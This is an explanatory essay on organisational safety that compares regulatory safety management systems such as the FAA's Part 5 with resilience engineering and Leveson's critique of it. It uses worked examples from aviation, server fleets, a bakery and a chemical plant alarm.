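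In 1972 a British committee under Lord Robens recommended that managers take responsibility for the risks of their own organisations. Parliament adopted the idea in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which requires employers to protect their staff as far as is reasonably practicable. The bakery would have to work out for itself what could go wrong with its van, including on the hill.

Major accidents led other regulators to require safety management systems too. In 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud of toxic dioxin. The European Seveso II directive later required companies that handled dangerous substances to have formal systems for managing safety. In 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump, and the night shift started the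 pump without knowing this. Lord Cullen's inquiry led to similar requirements for offshore operators.

According to Thomas, companies with a new general duty wanted to know exactly how to comply, so regulators built the SMS from activities that looked like good practice. Nobody derived it from a theory of accidents, and Thomas describes the modern SMS as an "arbitrary collection of activities". The collection may still work, but an activity's inclusion in the law is not evidence that it prevents accidents.

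### The American rule for aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards that national regulators turn into law. Its requirements for SMSs are in Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, and its *Safety Management Manual* (fourth edition, 2018) explains how to meet them. An amendment that applies from 26 November 2026 strengthens the annex's provisions on safety data (ICAO, *Amendment 2 to Annex 19*, 2026). ICAO's *Safety Intelligence Manual* now gives fuller guidance on collecting and analysing these data.

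The American version is Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, has required airlines to have an SMS since 2018. In 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Congress told the FAA to extend the requirement to aircraft manufacturers. The FAA also included several kinds of smaller operator. Its *Safety Management Systems* (2024), which introduced the change, argues that these organisations are closest to the hazards and know most about their own operations.

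| Organisation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Airlines that already had an SMS | Update it by 28 May 2025 |
| Existing charter, commuter and commercial air tour operators | Have a working SMS and declare compliance by 28 May 2027 |
| Existing manufacturers that hold both the design and the production approval for the same aircraft, engine or propeller | Submit a plan by 28 November 2024 and have a working SMS by 28 May 2027 |
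| Existing holders of a design approval who license another company to build the product | Same two dates |

These dates were still in force in the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2025), which gives the text of the rule as of 27 August 2025. New charter and air tour operators need an SMS from the start. A pilot who runs a charter business entirely alone is exempt from some duties, such as setting up a confidential employee reporting system.

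According to the FAA's *Part 5 FAQ* (2025), inspectors do not review an existing charter operator's SMS before it comes into use. The operator signs a declaration of compliance, and inspectors check the claim later during routine surveillance, so they might not notice for some time that an operator has documented an SMS but barely uses it.

Part 5 divides an SMS into four components. Safety policy sets out the organisation's aims and who is responsible for what. In safety risk management, staff look for hazards and decide how to control them. In safety assurance, they collect and assess data to check that the controls still work. Safety promotion consists of training and communication.

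### The accountable executive

Every organisation under Part 5 must name an accountable executive, who has final authority over its operations and controls the money and staff those operations need. The executive remains ultimately responsible for safety, whatever they delegate to others. They sign the safety policy and regularly review safety performance. The policy must include a code of ethics that makes safety the organisation's highest priority. The organisation must specify which levels of management may accept a risk.

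The people who decided to launch *Challenger* did not know the recent history of the booster seals. Part 5 would require managers to report regularly to the executive on how the SMS was performing, and would require the executive to order action if safety performance was poor. But it does not specify how much detail a report must contain, so a summary that leaves out the main warning, as NASA's one-page chart did, could probably satisfy it.

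When one person controls both safety and the budget, a safety manager does not have to ask another department for money. But this also leaves the decision with someone who feels the cost pressure in Rasmussen's model more than most.

### One hazard from start to finish

Suppose an airline wants to fly to a new airport, where a ridge keeps aircraft high until late in the approach. Part 5 requires safety risk management for new and revised systems and for new operating procedures, so the airline starts by describing the operation. It must consider the purpose of the flights, the terrain and weather, the procedures, and the people and equipment involved. Since the 2024 amendment, it must also consider interfaces, such as the one between its pilots and the local air traffic controllers. Listing the interfaces shows the airline where to look for interactions like the one that destroyed the Mars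 Polar Lander, but someone still has to think of the right question to ask about each interface.

The airline then identifies hazards. One is that controllers may not let aircraft descend until they are close to the runway. Pilots then have to lose height and speed quickly, which may lead to an unstable approach. According to ICAO, airlines judge an approach at a set height, usually between 500 and 1,500 feet above the ground. The approach is unstable if the aircraft's position, height, speed or configuration (the setting of its flaps and landing gear) is outside fixed limits. An unstable approach is a precursor of a runway excursion, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway.

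To assess the risk, the airline might use simulator trials and data from similar airports. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Part 5 requires the airline to have a process for this decision but sets no numerical limit, so two careful airlines could reach different decisions about the same runway.

This airline decides that the risk is too high. It plans to tell pilots to slow down and lower the landing gear earlier, and to abandon the landing if the approach is still unstable at 1,000 feet. It must first evaluate whether the risk will be acceptable with these controls in place. A control can create hazards of its own, as NASA's high-pressure leak test did, so the airline should ask where an aircraft that abandons its landing will go, and whether its path could cross that of another aircraft taking off.

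### Telling other organisations

The airline cannot remove the hazard alone, because controllers decide when its aircraft may descend. Part 5 requires it to notify any "interfacing person" who, to its knowledge, could address the hazard or reduce the risk. Interfacing persons are those who contribute to the safety of the airline's products and services, such as the controllers, the airport or the engine manufacturer. The airline must keep a record of each notice for at least two years.

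When the FAA (2024) announced the rule, it described this as a duty to share hazard information with other aviation organisations so that they could work on problems together. The legal text is narrower. It requires the airline to tell those who can fix the hazard, but may leave out others whom the hazard endangers. A rival airline flying to the same airport faces the same ridge but contributes nothing to the first airline's safety, so the rule probably does not require the first airline to tell it.

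An organisation covered by Part 5 must investigate the hazard notices it receives. Part 5 does not cover air traffic control, so it requires the airline to send the warning but does not require the controllers to act on it.

### Checking that the controls still work

Once flights begin, the airline moves on to safety assurance. Section 5.71 lists eight activities from which the airline must, at a minimum, collect data. The right-hand column below gives a hypothetical example of what each might reveal at the new airport.

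| Required activity | Possible finding |
|---|---|
| Monitoring operational processes | Flight data reveal more unstable approaches than expected. |
| Monitoring the operating environment for changes | Building work has closed part of the runway. |
| Auditing processes and systems | Some pilots never received the briefing on the new procedure. |
| Evaluating the SMS and operational processes | Hazard reports wait two months for an answer. |
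| Investigating incidents and accidents | An aircraft stopped only just before the end of the runway. |
| Investigating reports of possible non-compliance with regulations or risk controls | Captains are landing from approaches they should have abandoned. |
| Running a confidential reporting system for employees | Pilots feel under pressure to land because abandoned landings cost fuel. |
| Investigating hazard notices from outside | The airport warns that the runway becomes slippery in rain. |

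Several of these findings would mean little on their own. A two-month delay in answering reports looks like an administrative problem until someone connects it with the pilots' complaint about fuel. Turner found that nobody made such connections before the disasters he studied. Part 5 requires a process for analysing the data from all eight activities, which at least creates an opportunity to make these connections.

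The airline must also assess its safety performance against its objectives and look for controls that are not working. Suppose it finds that pilots are following the new procedure but unstable approaches are still increasing. Section 5.73 then requires it to return to safety risk management. It might discover that controllers now keep aircraft high for longer to reduce noise over a village. The procedure suited the airport as the airline first described it, but that description is now out of date. The airline has to revise the description, reassess the risk, and either choose a different control or persuade the controllers to change their practice.

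Pilots will need to know why their procedure has changed again. Part 5 requires the organisation to explain why it takes a safety action or introduces a procedure. A captain who knows about the noise restriction can also recognise the same hazard at another airport.

The airline must keep the results of its risk assessments for as long as the control remains relevant, but may discard safety assurance results after five years. NASA's troubles with the O-rings lasted more than eight years, from the first worrying tests to the loss of *Challenger*. An organisation that kept its safety assurance results only for the legal minimum could lose the early evidence of a similarly long-lasting hazard while the hazard was still there.

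### Deciding when a change is large enough to matter

Part 5 sets no number at which the airline must act on a rising rate. Many organisations use alert levels, values of an indicator, set in advance, at which someone must act. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation*, a note for a training workshop, derives them from the indicator's own history. The analyst takes the average of the previous period's figures, μ, and their standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely they scatter around the average. For *N* figures *x*, the formula is

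σ = √(Σ(*x* − μ)² / *N*)

and the alert lines for the new period are at μ + σ, μ + 2σ and μ + 3σ.

Suppose the airline averaged 10 unstable approaches per 1,000 flights across all its routes last year, with a standard deviation of 2 between months. This year's lines are at 12, 14 and 16. In three successive months, the rate is 12.4, 13.1 and 12.6. None of these is alarming alone, and a manager could truthfully report that 98.7% of approaches were stable over that period. ICAO's *Safety Performance Management Methodologies Series Runway Excursion* gives at least 99% as a typical industry benchmark, which the airline only just met last year.

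The third edition of ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2013) says an organisation should act if one figure is above the top alert line, two in a row are above the middle line, or three in a row are above the lowest. The airline's three months meet the last condition. ICAO leaves this rule out of the fourth edition's discussion of alert lines and suggests instead that the different lines correspond to different levels of management and degrees of urgency.

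Three months in a row above the lowest line is a useful test because it seldom happens by chance. If monthly rates vary independently in a bell-shaped pattern, about 16% of months will be above that line even when nothing has changed. The chance of three given months all being above it is 0.16³, or about 1 in 250. An airline that investigated every month above the line would have about two false alarms a year for each indicator. Under the 2013 rule, each indicator would produce about one false alarm every 18 years, so an airline with 20 indicators could expect roughly one a year. Transport Canada's *Airworthiness Manual Advisory (AMA) No. 571.101/1* describes the same compromise for failures of aircraft parts. It says the alert level must not be so high that a major increase goes unnoticed, or so low that ordinary variation keeps triggering alerts.

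Runs also help to reveal small but lasting changes. Suppose the true rate rises by a fifth, to 12 per 1,000, and the scatter stays the same. An airline that waited for a single month above 16 would take about 44 months on average to notice. One that waited for three months in a row above 12 would take about 14, which is still a long time to fly with a control that has stopped working. *Looking for Signals on SPC charts*, a guide to this kind of chart, also recommends looking beyond a single high limit, because such a limit is good only at detecting large shifts.

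Small operators have more difficulty detecting a change in the rate because random variation is larger when there are fewer flights. For an airline with 2,500 flights a month, random variation would produce a standard deviation of about 2 per 1,000. With 250 flights a month, it would be more than 6, and the top line would be at about 29, so the rate would have to nearly triple before a typical month crossed it. Accident counts are even less useful, which is a good reason to count unstable approaches instead. ICAO's *Case Study N° 9*, a training exercise, uses five years of data with three to six accidents a year. The top line for those figures is between seven and eight, so accidents could almost double before a single year crossed it.

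Recalculating the lines every year can hide drift. If the airline does nothing and its average settles at 12, next year's lines will be at 14, 16 and 18. The three months that should have led to action would all fall below the lowest line. NASA did something similar when it accepted erosion of the O-rings and judged later damage against earlier damage. Guidance from Tanzania's aviation regulator, the TCAA, makes this mistake easier to make, because it treats the number of occurrences as acceptable as long as the rate stays within the alert level. Such a rate is normal for that airline, but it may never have been safe.

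A target fixed in advance gives some protection, because it does not rise with last year's results. In ICAO's example, the baseline is 100 runway excursions per million aircraft movements in 2018, and the plan is to halve that rate by 2022, with targets of 78 for 2019 and 64 for 2020. The airline could also keep its original baseline on the chart beside the current one.

ICAO cautions that alert levels were designed for purely technical systems, such as aircraft engines, which produce plenty of reliable measurements, and that they are less meaningful where people are part of the system. Annex 19 does not require an alert level for every indicator. An unstable approach, for example, depends on pilots and controllers as well as machinery, so an alert is a reason to investigate, and the absence of one is weak evidence that approaches are safe.

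### What an SMS can miss

An airline can set an alert level only for something it has thought of measuring. The legal definition of a hazard has a similar limit, since it covers conditions and objects that could "foreseeably" contribute to an accident or incident. The FAA proposed widening it to anything with the "potential to" contribute, but kept "foreseeably". The narrower wording is defensible because almost any object has the potential to contribute to some accident, and no airline could analyse them all. But an organisation with little imagination will list few hazards, and its indicators may all look good despite the hazards it has missed.

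Some of the eight activities do not depend on the list. An employee can report something odd without knowing which hazard it belongs to, and a warning from outside may concern a danger the airline has never considered. ICAO notes that data that at first seem unrelated to safety can later prove critical. Such data can help only if the airline keeps them and somebody reads them, even when they fit none of the categories in its database.

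ICAO also lists a constant value, such as zero, as a reason to drop or change an indicator. That is reasonable for an executive's monthly summary, but risky for indicators that track rare and serious precursors. A count of eroded O-rings would have been zero after the first Shuttle flight, but it was one of the most important numbers in the programme after the second.

Organisations keep other indicators because they are easy to count. Shareef and Perkins (2024) write that aviation has done an excellent job with easily measured risks, such as unstable approaches. They would like airlines to find a way to measure how well pilots follow standard procedures as well. ICAO similarly advises organisations to choose useful indicators, "not only ones which are easy to measure". It also advises against targets for the number of safety reports, because a maximum discourages people from reporting and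 a minimum encourages them to report trivial things.

Even the airline's carefully chosen indicator could be misleading. Suppose that last year its pilots had 10 unstable approaches per 1,000 flights and abandoned six of the landings. This year they have eight and abandon two. The indicator has improved by a fifth, but landings from unstable approaches have risen from four to six per 1,000 flights. The airline can get both counts from flight data, but it can't tell from that data how many first officers wanted to abandon the landing and kept quiet.

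## What does resilience engineering add?

A safety management system works from a list of hazards. Resilience engineers argue that no such list can be complete, because equipment, staff and surroundings keep changing, and nobody will think of some combinations of ordinary events until they happen. They conclude that an organisation should also monitor its own capacity to cope, which it will need whatever goes wrong.

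Two of the field's founders, the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel and the American safety researcher David Woods, had worked on how people control complex machinery since the Three Mile Island accident. Woods distinguishes robustness, the ability to deal with anticipated problems, from resilience, the ability to deal with surprises. A spare tyre makes the bakery's van robust against a puncture, but it doesn't help when a flood closes the bridge. The bread then arrives only if the driver has spare time, knows another route and is allowed to change the order of his stops. These would also help with other surprises because they aren't specific to floods.

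*How Resilient Is Your Organisation?* (Hollnagel, 2010) uses a broader definition, which also covers the spare tyre. It defines resilience as the ability to adjust before, during or after a disturbance and so keep operating in both expected and unexpected conditions.

### The job on paper and the job in practice

Resilience engineers distinguish "work as imagined", the job as procedures describe it, from "work as done", the job as people carry it out. Abbott (2019), in *Beyond Traditional SMS*, applies the distinction to air traffic management, where engineers, technical writers and policy staff design the work. Controllers sit on the design teams, but he argues that a gap between the two always remains because nobody fully understands how the parts of the system will interact. He expects the gap to be wider in systems that are harder to understand.

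Suppose the bakery's delivery sheet tells the driver to unload in a café's loading bay. On Tuesdays a rubbish lorry blocks the bay, so he parks on the pavement round the corner and rings the owner, who comes out to help. If his manager asked whether he followed the sheet, he would probably say yes. She would learn more by riding in the van, or by asking what he does when the bay is blocked.

The gap is not necessarily a hazard. The phone call gets the bread delivered, while the parking forces pedestrians into the road, and a manager who enforced the sheet would stop both. Practice drifts towards the limit of safe operation through small adjustments like these, but people also use them to keep problems from spreading. Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020), a blog post on this debate, points out that investigators often notice such adjustments only when they have contributed to an incident.

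### Learning from ordinary days

Hollnagel calls the usual approach Safety-I, which aims for as few things as possible to go wrong. Safety-II aims for as many things as possible to go right, and safety staff study how people achieve this. In a talk to health workers, Hollnagel (2017) asked how anyone could learn about safety from situations where it was absent. Accidents are also rare. Commercial aviation has less than one per million operations, so an investigator who studies only accidents ignores almost all the evidence about how people do the work.

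The airline in the last section had 10 unstable approaches per 1,000 flights. Its safety staff would normally investigate those ten. In a Safety-II study they would also talk to some of the crews on the other 990, and might discover that many had an easy descent because one experienced controller knows about the ridge and clears aircraft to descend early. This practice isn't in any procedure. The airline would then know that its good record depends partly on one person's habit, and that unstable approaches may become more common when she retires.

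An airline that studies only its successful flights cannot tell which of its crews' habits help. Hollnagel holds that people work in much the same way whether the outcome is good or bad. If he is right, the habits that crews report after good landings may be just as common before bad ones. The airline needs to compare the two groups of flights to find out.

### The four potentials and the Resilience Analysis Grid

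Hollnagel divides resilience into four abilities: to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. He later renamed them potentials. The Resilience Analysis Grid is a set of questions about each one. The table below paraphrases some of these questions and adds answers for the bakery.

| Potential | Overall question | More detailed question | The bakery's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond | How ready is the organisation to act when something unexpected happens? | How fast can it respond, and for how long? | It can hire a van in two hours and afford one for a week. |
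| Monitor | How well does it detect changes that may affect its work? | How does it establish that its indicators are valid? | The owner tracks fuel use but has never checked whether it is related to danger. |
| Learn | How well does it use opportunities to learn from the past? | Does it consider successes as well as failures? | It reviews collisions only, and has had one in six years. |
| Anticipate | How much effort does it put into what may happen next? | How far ahead does it look? | Nobody has planned for next year's bridge repairs. |

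An assessor rates each potential as excellent, satisfactory, acceptable, unacceptable, deficient or missing. The rating should reflect how the organisation normally works, regardless of recent accidents. Hollnagel does not combine the ratings into one score, because the right balance between the potentials depends on the work. For a fire brigade, responding well matters more than looking far ahead. He believes that every organisation puts some effort into responding, but fewer keep up their monitoring, particularly after a long stable period, and very few seriously try to anticipate. He offers no survey to support this, but NASA's confidence after 24 safe flights fits the pattern.

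He says a monitoring indicator should reliably precede the event it warns of, and that people can interpret it only if they understand how their organisation works. He warns that people without this understanding tend to choose indicators based on spurious correlations.

The ratings are opinions, however, and an organisation that is bad at noticing problems may not notice this weakness in itself. When researchers tried the grid with nuclear plant operators, the operators believed that predefined procedures could deal with any anomaly. That belief would worry a resilience engineer, but it might have led the operators to rate themselves highly for responding. The researchers rewrote the questions around specific anomalies that could lead to a severe accident. In another version, operators mainly answered questions about responding and monitoring, while safety staff answered those about learning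 and anticipating. This puts each question to the people who know most about it, but it gives up the chance to compare the two groups' beliefs.

A test would be better evidence than a rating. The bakery's owner could take away the van keys one morning without warning and time how long staff took to start delivering the bread.

### How ordinary variations can add up

Patriarca (2021) presents the grid alongside another typical tool of the field, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Hollnagel also developed. The name refers to resonance in physics, where small pushes that arrive in step can produce a large swing. Analysts use FRAM to look for accidents that can happen without a broken part or a serious mistake.

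The analyst first lists the activities, or functions, that make up the work. Each function has an output and up to five other connections: the input that starts it, the preconditions that must hold, the resources it uses, the controls that guide it, and the time limits on it. The analyst then notes how each output normally varies, for instance by coming late, and traces how this affects the functions that depend on it. Finally, the analyst looks for a way to dampen or monitor any dangerous combination of variations.

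Suppose the bakery's van usually passes a school at 8.10, and children start crossing the road at 8.30. Baking sometimes finishes 8 minutes late, loading sometimes takes 7 minutes longer, and traffic sometimes adds 6. With any two of these delays, the van still passes by 8.25. With all three, it passes at 8.31, when children are crossing, and the driver is going fast because the shops open at a fixed time. The children are now in danger, although nothing has failed and each delay is routine.

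If each delay occurred on one morning in ten, independently of the others, all three would coincide on one morning in 1,000, or once every four years at 250 deliveries a year. But cold weather may slow the dough, the loading and the traffic together. Suppose one morning in ten is cold, and each delay then has a 50% chance of occurring, independently of the other two. Each delay can still occur on one morning in ten overall, but all three now coincide on about one morning in 80, or three times a year. Someone who tracked each delay separately would see no difference between the two cases.

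FRAM analysts usually draw these connections without calculating probabilities, but the bakery could still act on the drawing. It could record when the van passes the school, and use another road whenever the van leaves more than 10 minutes late.

The drawing soon becomes unwieldy. Any output can feed any of the other five connections of every other function, so four functions allow 60 possible links, and 20 allow 1,900. Analysts have to decide which links to examine, and they can't find a combination involving an activity they left out. FRAM adds activities to the list that nobody would have considered because nothing was wrong with them, but the list can still be incomplete.

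### Three ways that capacity runs out

Woods's theory of graceful extensibility concerns how systems respond to surprises that exceed what they can normally handle. A brittle system collapses, while one with graceful extensibility finds extra capacity and keeps working. In his account, every person, team or machine has a limit and will eventually be pushed to it. Each therefore needs a way to recognise when its limit is near and get more capacity. None can hold enough in reserve for everything, so each depends on its neighbours, which can also make matters worse. Woods describes three common patterns of breakdown.

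#### Decompensation

In decompensation, a system compensates for a growing problem until it no longer can. A hospital ward may treat the same number of patients each day while nurses skip breaks and managers borrow staff from other wards. That number looks normal until the other wards have no staff to spare.

Suppose a website has 300 servers, each able to handle 100 requests a second. Users send 18,000 requests a second, so the site needs 180 servers. A faulty update then disables 20 servers every ten minutes. If requests arrive at random and take 10 milliseconds each on average, a standard queueing formula gives a mean response time of 10/(1 − *u*) milliseconds, where *u* is the share of the remaining capacity in use.

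| Minutes after the fault starts | Working servers | Requests the fleet could handle per second | Requests it handles per second | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 | 18,000 | 25 ms |
| 20 | 260 | 26,000 | 18,000 | 33 ms |
| 40 | 220 | 22,000 | 18,000 | 55 ms |
| 50 | 200 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 100 ms |
| 70 | 160 | 16,000 | 16,000 | Keeps rising |

A chart of requests handled stays flat for the first hour, but spare capacity falls from the start and response time more than doubles by minute 40. The observable sign of decompensation is that the same output takes more effort or time.

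The time left is the spare capacity divided by the rate of loss. After 20 minutes, the fleet has 80 spare servers and is losing two a minute, so it has 40 minutes left. If engineers need half an hour to stop the update, they must start by minute 30, when 60 spare servers, half the original number, are still working and the site is answering every request. If the fleet were losing only one server a minute, those 60 spares would last an hour. An alert set at a fixed percentage of spare capacity doesn't account for this difference. A better alert would compare the time left with the time it takes for help to arrive.

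#### Working at cross purposes

Here each part of an organisation meets its own goal at the expense of the whole. Leveson (2026) notes in *Safety-III* that shortening the queue in a hospital's emergency department may cause problems in the departments that receive the patients. Similarly, the airline's controllers kept aircraft high to reduce noise over a village, which left pilots with steeper descents. The sign to look for is one group's indicator improving while a neighbouring group's gets worse, which is easy to miss if the two groups report to different managers.

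#### Outdated behaviour

People can also go on doing what used to work after conditions have changed. *Outmaneuvering Complexity in Worlds of Surprise* (Woods, 2019) lists two symptoms: people keep using old models long after they stop applying, and they discount anomalies that conflict with those models. A reviewer could therefore count the anomalies that staff have explained away without changing anything. For the O-rings at NASA and Thiokol, that count would have been high. Any one explanation may well be correct, but a growing number suggests that the staff's model is out of date.

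### What software engineers found when they compared failures

Software companies deal with small failures all the time, so they are a convenient place to study how people cope. In March 2017, about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Woods's group at Ohio State University met in New York to compare such failures. Their report, SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* (2017), is named after the snowstorm that stranded some of them there.

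Each company's engineers chose one anomaly and presented their internal review of it. Engineers from the other companies then questioned them, and the next day everyone looked for common themes. The Ohio State researchers guided the discussion and could follow the technical talk because they had spent weeks at the companies over the previous year.

In one case, engineers setting up a single test server edited an automated installation recipe to fetch the newest version of the Apache web server. By default, the change went to the whole fleet of several hundred servers, in batches ten minutes apart, and the new version would not start. As in the worked example, the engineers had to estimate how many machines they could lose while they looked for a fix. Some of their monitoring tools also ran on Apache and failed with it. The site survived on a handful of servers that had kept the old version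 because their automatic updating was already broken. If an auditor had found and repaired that fault a week earlier, those servers would have failed too.

The second case involved Travis CI, a service that hundreds of teams at one company used to build and test software. It stopped responding, and the engineers repeatedly restarted parts of it without lasting success. They eventually suspected a message server run by an outside provider, although its console showed it as healthy and the provider assured them that it was. Moving to a new message server solved the problem. They would normally have used Travis CI itself to make the move, but they had prepared a fallback.

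In the third case, even simple commands on a main server took minutes because Logstash, a log-processing program on another machine, had slowed down and blocked the flow of records. Partly to satisfy auditors, the company had installed a tool that logged every command an operator typed. The tool held up each command while it tried to write to the blocked log, so every attempt to diagnose the fault was slow too.

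SNAFUcatchers call these circular dependencies "strange loops" and found one in each case. They write that it is not clear how to manage the risks of these loops. The Travis CI fallback suggests one precaution, which is to keep a way to repair the system without relying on the parts that may fail.

All three vulnerabilities had existed for weeks or months before a minor event set them off, and in each case the experts discovered that the system did not work as they had thought. People can't see software directly, so they infer what it is doing from their screens, and their picture goes out of date as others change the code. The report generalises this as "Woods' theorem": as a system grows more complex, any one person's model of it rapidly becomes less accurate. This is an observation, not a mathematical theorem. One participant said that the group's skill lay less in having a good model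 than in updating it efficiently.

The engineers could tell from their alerts that something was wrong, but rarely what. SNAFUcatchers explain that companies usually configure monitoring tools for problems they expect, while unexpected problems are the hardest to handle. Reviews after incidents could correct people's understanding of the system, but the companies seldom compared one review with another, and one participant described the library of past incidents as a "write-only memory". The reviews also rarely examined staffing or pressure to release software, so the engineers missed much of what Turner and Rasmussen would have looked for.

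The study is small, and the companies chose its three cases, presumably favouring interesting ones, so surprises in all three were to be expected. The report describes the cases as anomalies that engineers caught before an outage, but in the Travis CI case users had lost the service. The study didn't compare these companies with ones that coped badly, so it can't show that any particular skill prevents outages. It is better evidence that capable people who run a system every day can be wrong about how it works.

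The participants also proposed the term "dark debt" for vulnerabilities that lie in the interactions between parts and stay invisible until something goes wrong. They expected critics to say that better design and testing would prevent such failures, and replied that companies had already used these methods on the systems that failed. That shows the methods were insufficient as the companies used them, but it does not show that the vulnerabilities were impossible to find. A list of which monitoring tools ran on Apache would have exposed one of them.

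### Is Safety-I a caricature?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of Safety-II. In *Safety III* (2020), she argues that what Hollnagel calls Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. In her 2026 paper, she adds that a purely reactive approach has never existed, and that hospitals, for example, do not wait for infections before sterilising instruments. The American aviation rule supports her claim, since it requires airlines to look for hazards before introducing a new operation.

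Hollnagel's Safety-I is not purely reactive, because it includes acting on unacceptable risks as well as on accidents. Abbott, who shares Hollnagel's view, quotes "Collect, Find, Fix", a slogan from the FAA's air traffic organisation, as an example of Safety-I. An organisation can also have forward-looking procedures and still wait for damage, as NASA did with the O-rings. Safety-I recognisably describes how some organisations behave, but it is unfair to safety engineering as a profession. In *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, Lawton (2018) sensibly concludes that poor practice in hospitals in the name of Safety-I is no reason to dismiss the approach.

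One reply to Leveson, the Danish Society for Patient Safety's *Safety III; more of a prequel than a sequel*, traces her own approach to models and methods from the Second World War. That may be a fair point about novelty, but it doesn't affect whether she is right about Safety-I.

### Are the ideas too vague to test?

Hollnagel writes that if more things go right, fewer will go wrong, because nothing can go right and wrong at the same time. Leveson's counterexample is a chemical plant that meets its production quota and also poisons its surroundings. The rule can also fail when an organisation grows. An airline that goes from 1,000 flights with 10 unstable approaches to 2,000 flights with 15 has more successes and more failures.

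Hollnagel's claim holds for a fixed number of flights if each counts as either safe or unsafe and nothing else matters. But then increasing the number of safe flights is the same as reducing the number of unsafe ones, so Safety-II has no separate goal. This objection doesn't affect its advice on method, because an airline can learn from watching ordinary flights however it describes its goal.

Leveson also argues that learning from success breeds overconfidence. The Shuttle's early record supports this, but her argument applies only to learning from success alone, and Hollnagel's grid also includes questions about whether an organisation learns from its failures. She is also too harsh in saying that the Safety-II literature offers no way to anticipate events, because analysts can use FRAM before anything has gone wrong.

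Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, quote five different engineering definitions of resilience and conclude that it remains poorly defined and difficult to measure. They propose building a quantitative version from existing methods for repairable equipment. Resilience engineers can already count some of what they care about, such as the fleet's spare servers, but a team's readiness to improvise is hard to quantify.

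The different names also make results hard to attribute. Cooper (2020), in *The Emperor has no clothes*, treats resilience engineering, Safety-II, "Safety Differently" and "Human and Organizational Performance" as one movement under several names. If a company adopts one of these and has fewer accidents, it is unclear which of the others should get any credit.

Hollnagel introduced the grid without data showing that higher ratings go with fewer accidents. He argues that resilience is something an organisation does, so it needs different measures from traditional safety. This is reasonable, since an organisation can have a clean record through luck. But it also rules out the most obvious test of the theory, which is to compare ratings with accidents, so its supporters need to offer another. They could check whether organisations with higher ratings recover faster in unannounced drills.

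### Should safety depend on people adapting?

As Surfing Complexity describes the dispute, Leveson thinks that if a system is safe only because people adapt, its designers have not done their job. Resilience engineers reply that every design is incomplete, so people will always have to fill the gaps. Leveson prefers to remove the hazard altogether. For example, a hospital can use feeding tubes whose connectors do not fit its oxygen lines, so that staff do not have to remember to keep them apart.

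The two positions are closer than they sound. Leveson also wants designers to leave people room to be flexible and handle unexpected events, and resilience engineers have no reason to object to safer connectors. Both sides can find support in the Apache case. An engineer could have removed the hazard in advance by making the installation tool change one server at a time by default. Once the servers began to fail, the site depended on people who could work out what was happening without some of their monitoring tools.

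## Where do the three approaches disagree?

Leveson and the resilience engineers disagree about how to design a system, but the people who run one face a similar choice whenever its equipment doesn't work quite as intended. Suppose a tank in a chemical plant has an alarm that sounds when the liquid gets too high. It goes off about 40 times in an eight-hour shift, nearly always because a pump makes waves on the surface. Operators are supposed to check the tank each time, which takes three minutes. For months they have instead silenced the alarm and carried on working.

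### One alarm, three investigations

In a high-reliability organisation, a supervisor who noticed this habit would treat it as a symptom and ask the operators about it. *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience* (Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods, 2022) calls such clues weak signals, because they have no clear link to danger when they appear. The supervisor might find that experienced operators respond to the alarm by glancing at an outflow gauge, which shows whether the tank is actually filling, while the two newest operators have copied only the button-pressing. She would also ask which other alarms people silence.

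Under an SMS, the safety manager would log the hazard that operators may miss a genuine high level, and make an instrument engineer responsible for it. The engineer sets the alarm to sound only if the level stays high for 20 seconds, and the count falls to five a shift. The manager keeps counting, and eight months later the number is back at 30 because a contractor has replaced the sensor and left out the delay. The supervisor's conversation with the operators would not have revealed this, because it took place before the contractor replaced the sensor.

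A resilience engineer would ask why operators find it useful to silence the alarm. Checking it 40 times would take two hours, a quarter of one operator's shift, and last year the company cut the crew from three operators to two. When the plant starts up, ten alarms may sound in 20 minutes, and checking them all would take 30 of the 40 minutes that the two operators have between them. If a manager banned the silence button, the operators would have ten minutes left for the start-up. Dekker and colleagues describe this kind of inquiry as monitoring the organisational pressures that drive local adaptations. In this plant the pressure comes from the staffing cut, which will cause trouble elsewhere even after the engineer has fixed the alarm.

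A good investigator working under an SMS might ask all of these questions, and the American aviation rule would allow it. The approaches differ mainly in which questions they make routine. They also suggest different instructions for tonight's shift, before anyone has fixed the problem. A strict manager would insist on all 40 checks, while a resilience engineer might let the experienced operators keep using the gauge. If the plant followed the flight deck's rule, either operator could postpone the start-up.

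### Listing hazards or preparing for surprises

Long before resilience engineering existed, the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means preventing harm, with resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur. He did so in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident. He wanted a balance of the two. He argued that a society that guarded against every conceivable danger would use up the resources it needed to respond, and that one relying on resilience alone would be overwhelmed.

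Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) leaned further towards resilience. Short's *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990) summarises it as arguing that anticipation is the better strategy only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. If either condition fails, prevention may do more harm than good.

We can use the bakery to test the part about prediction. Suppose its van fails to start on ten mornings a year, and each failure costs £150 in lost sales. Renting a garage for £300 a year would prevent the failures caused by cold, while an agreement to borrow a neighbour's van for £800 a year would prevent the lost sales whatever the cause. If cold causes eight of the ten failures, the garage saves £900 a year after its cost and the agreement saves £700. If cold causes only three, the garage saves £150 and the agreement still saves £700. The owner should choose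 the garage only if she knows that cold is the main cause.

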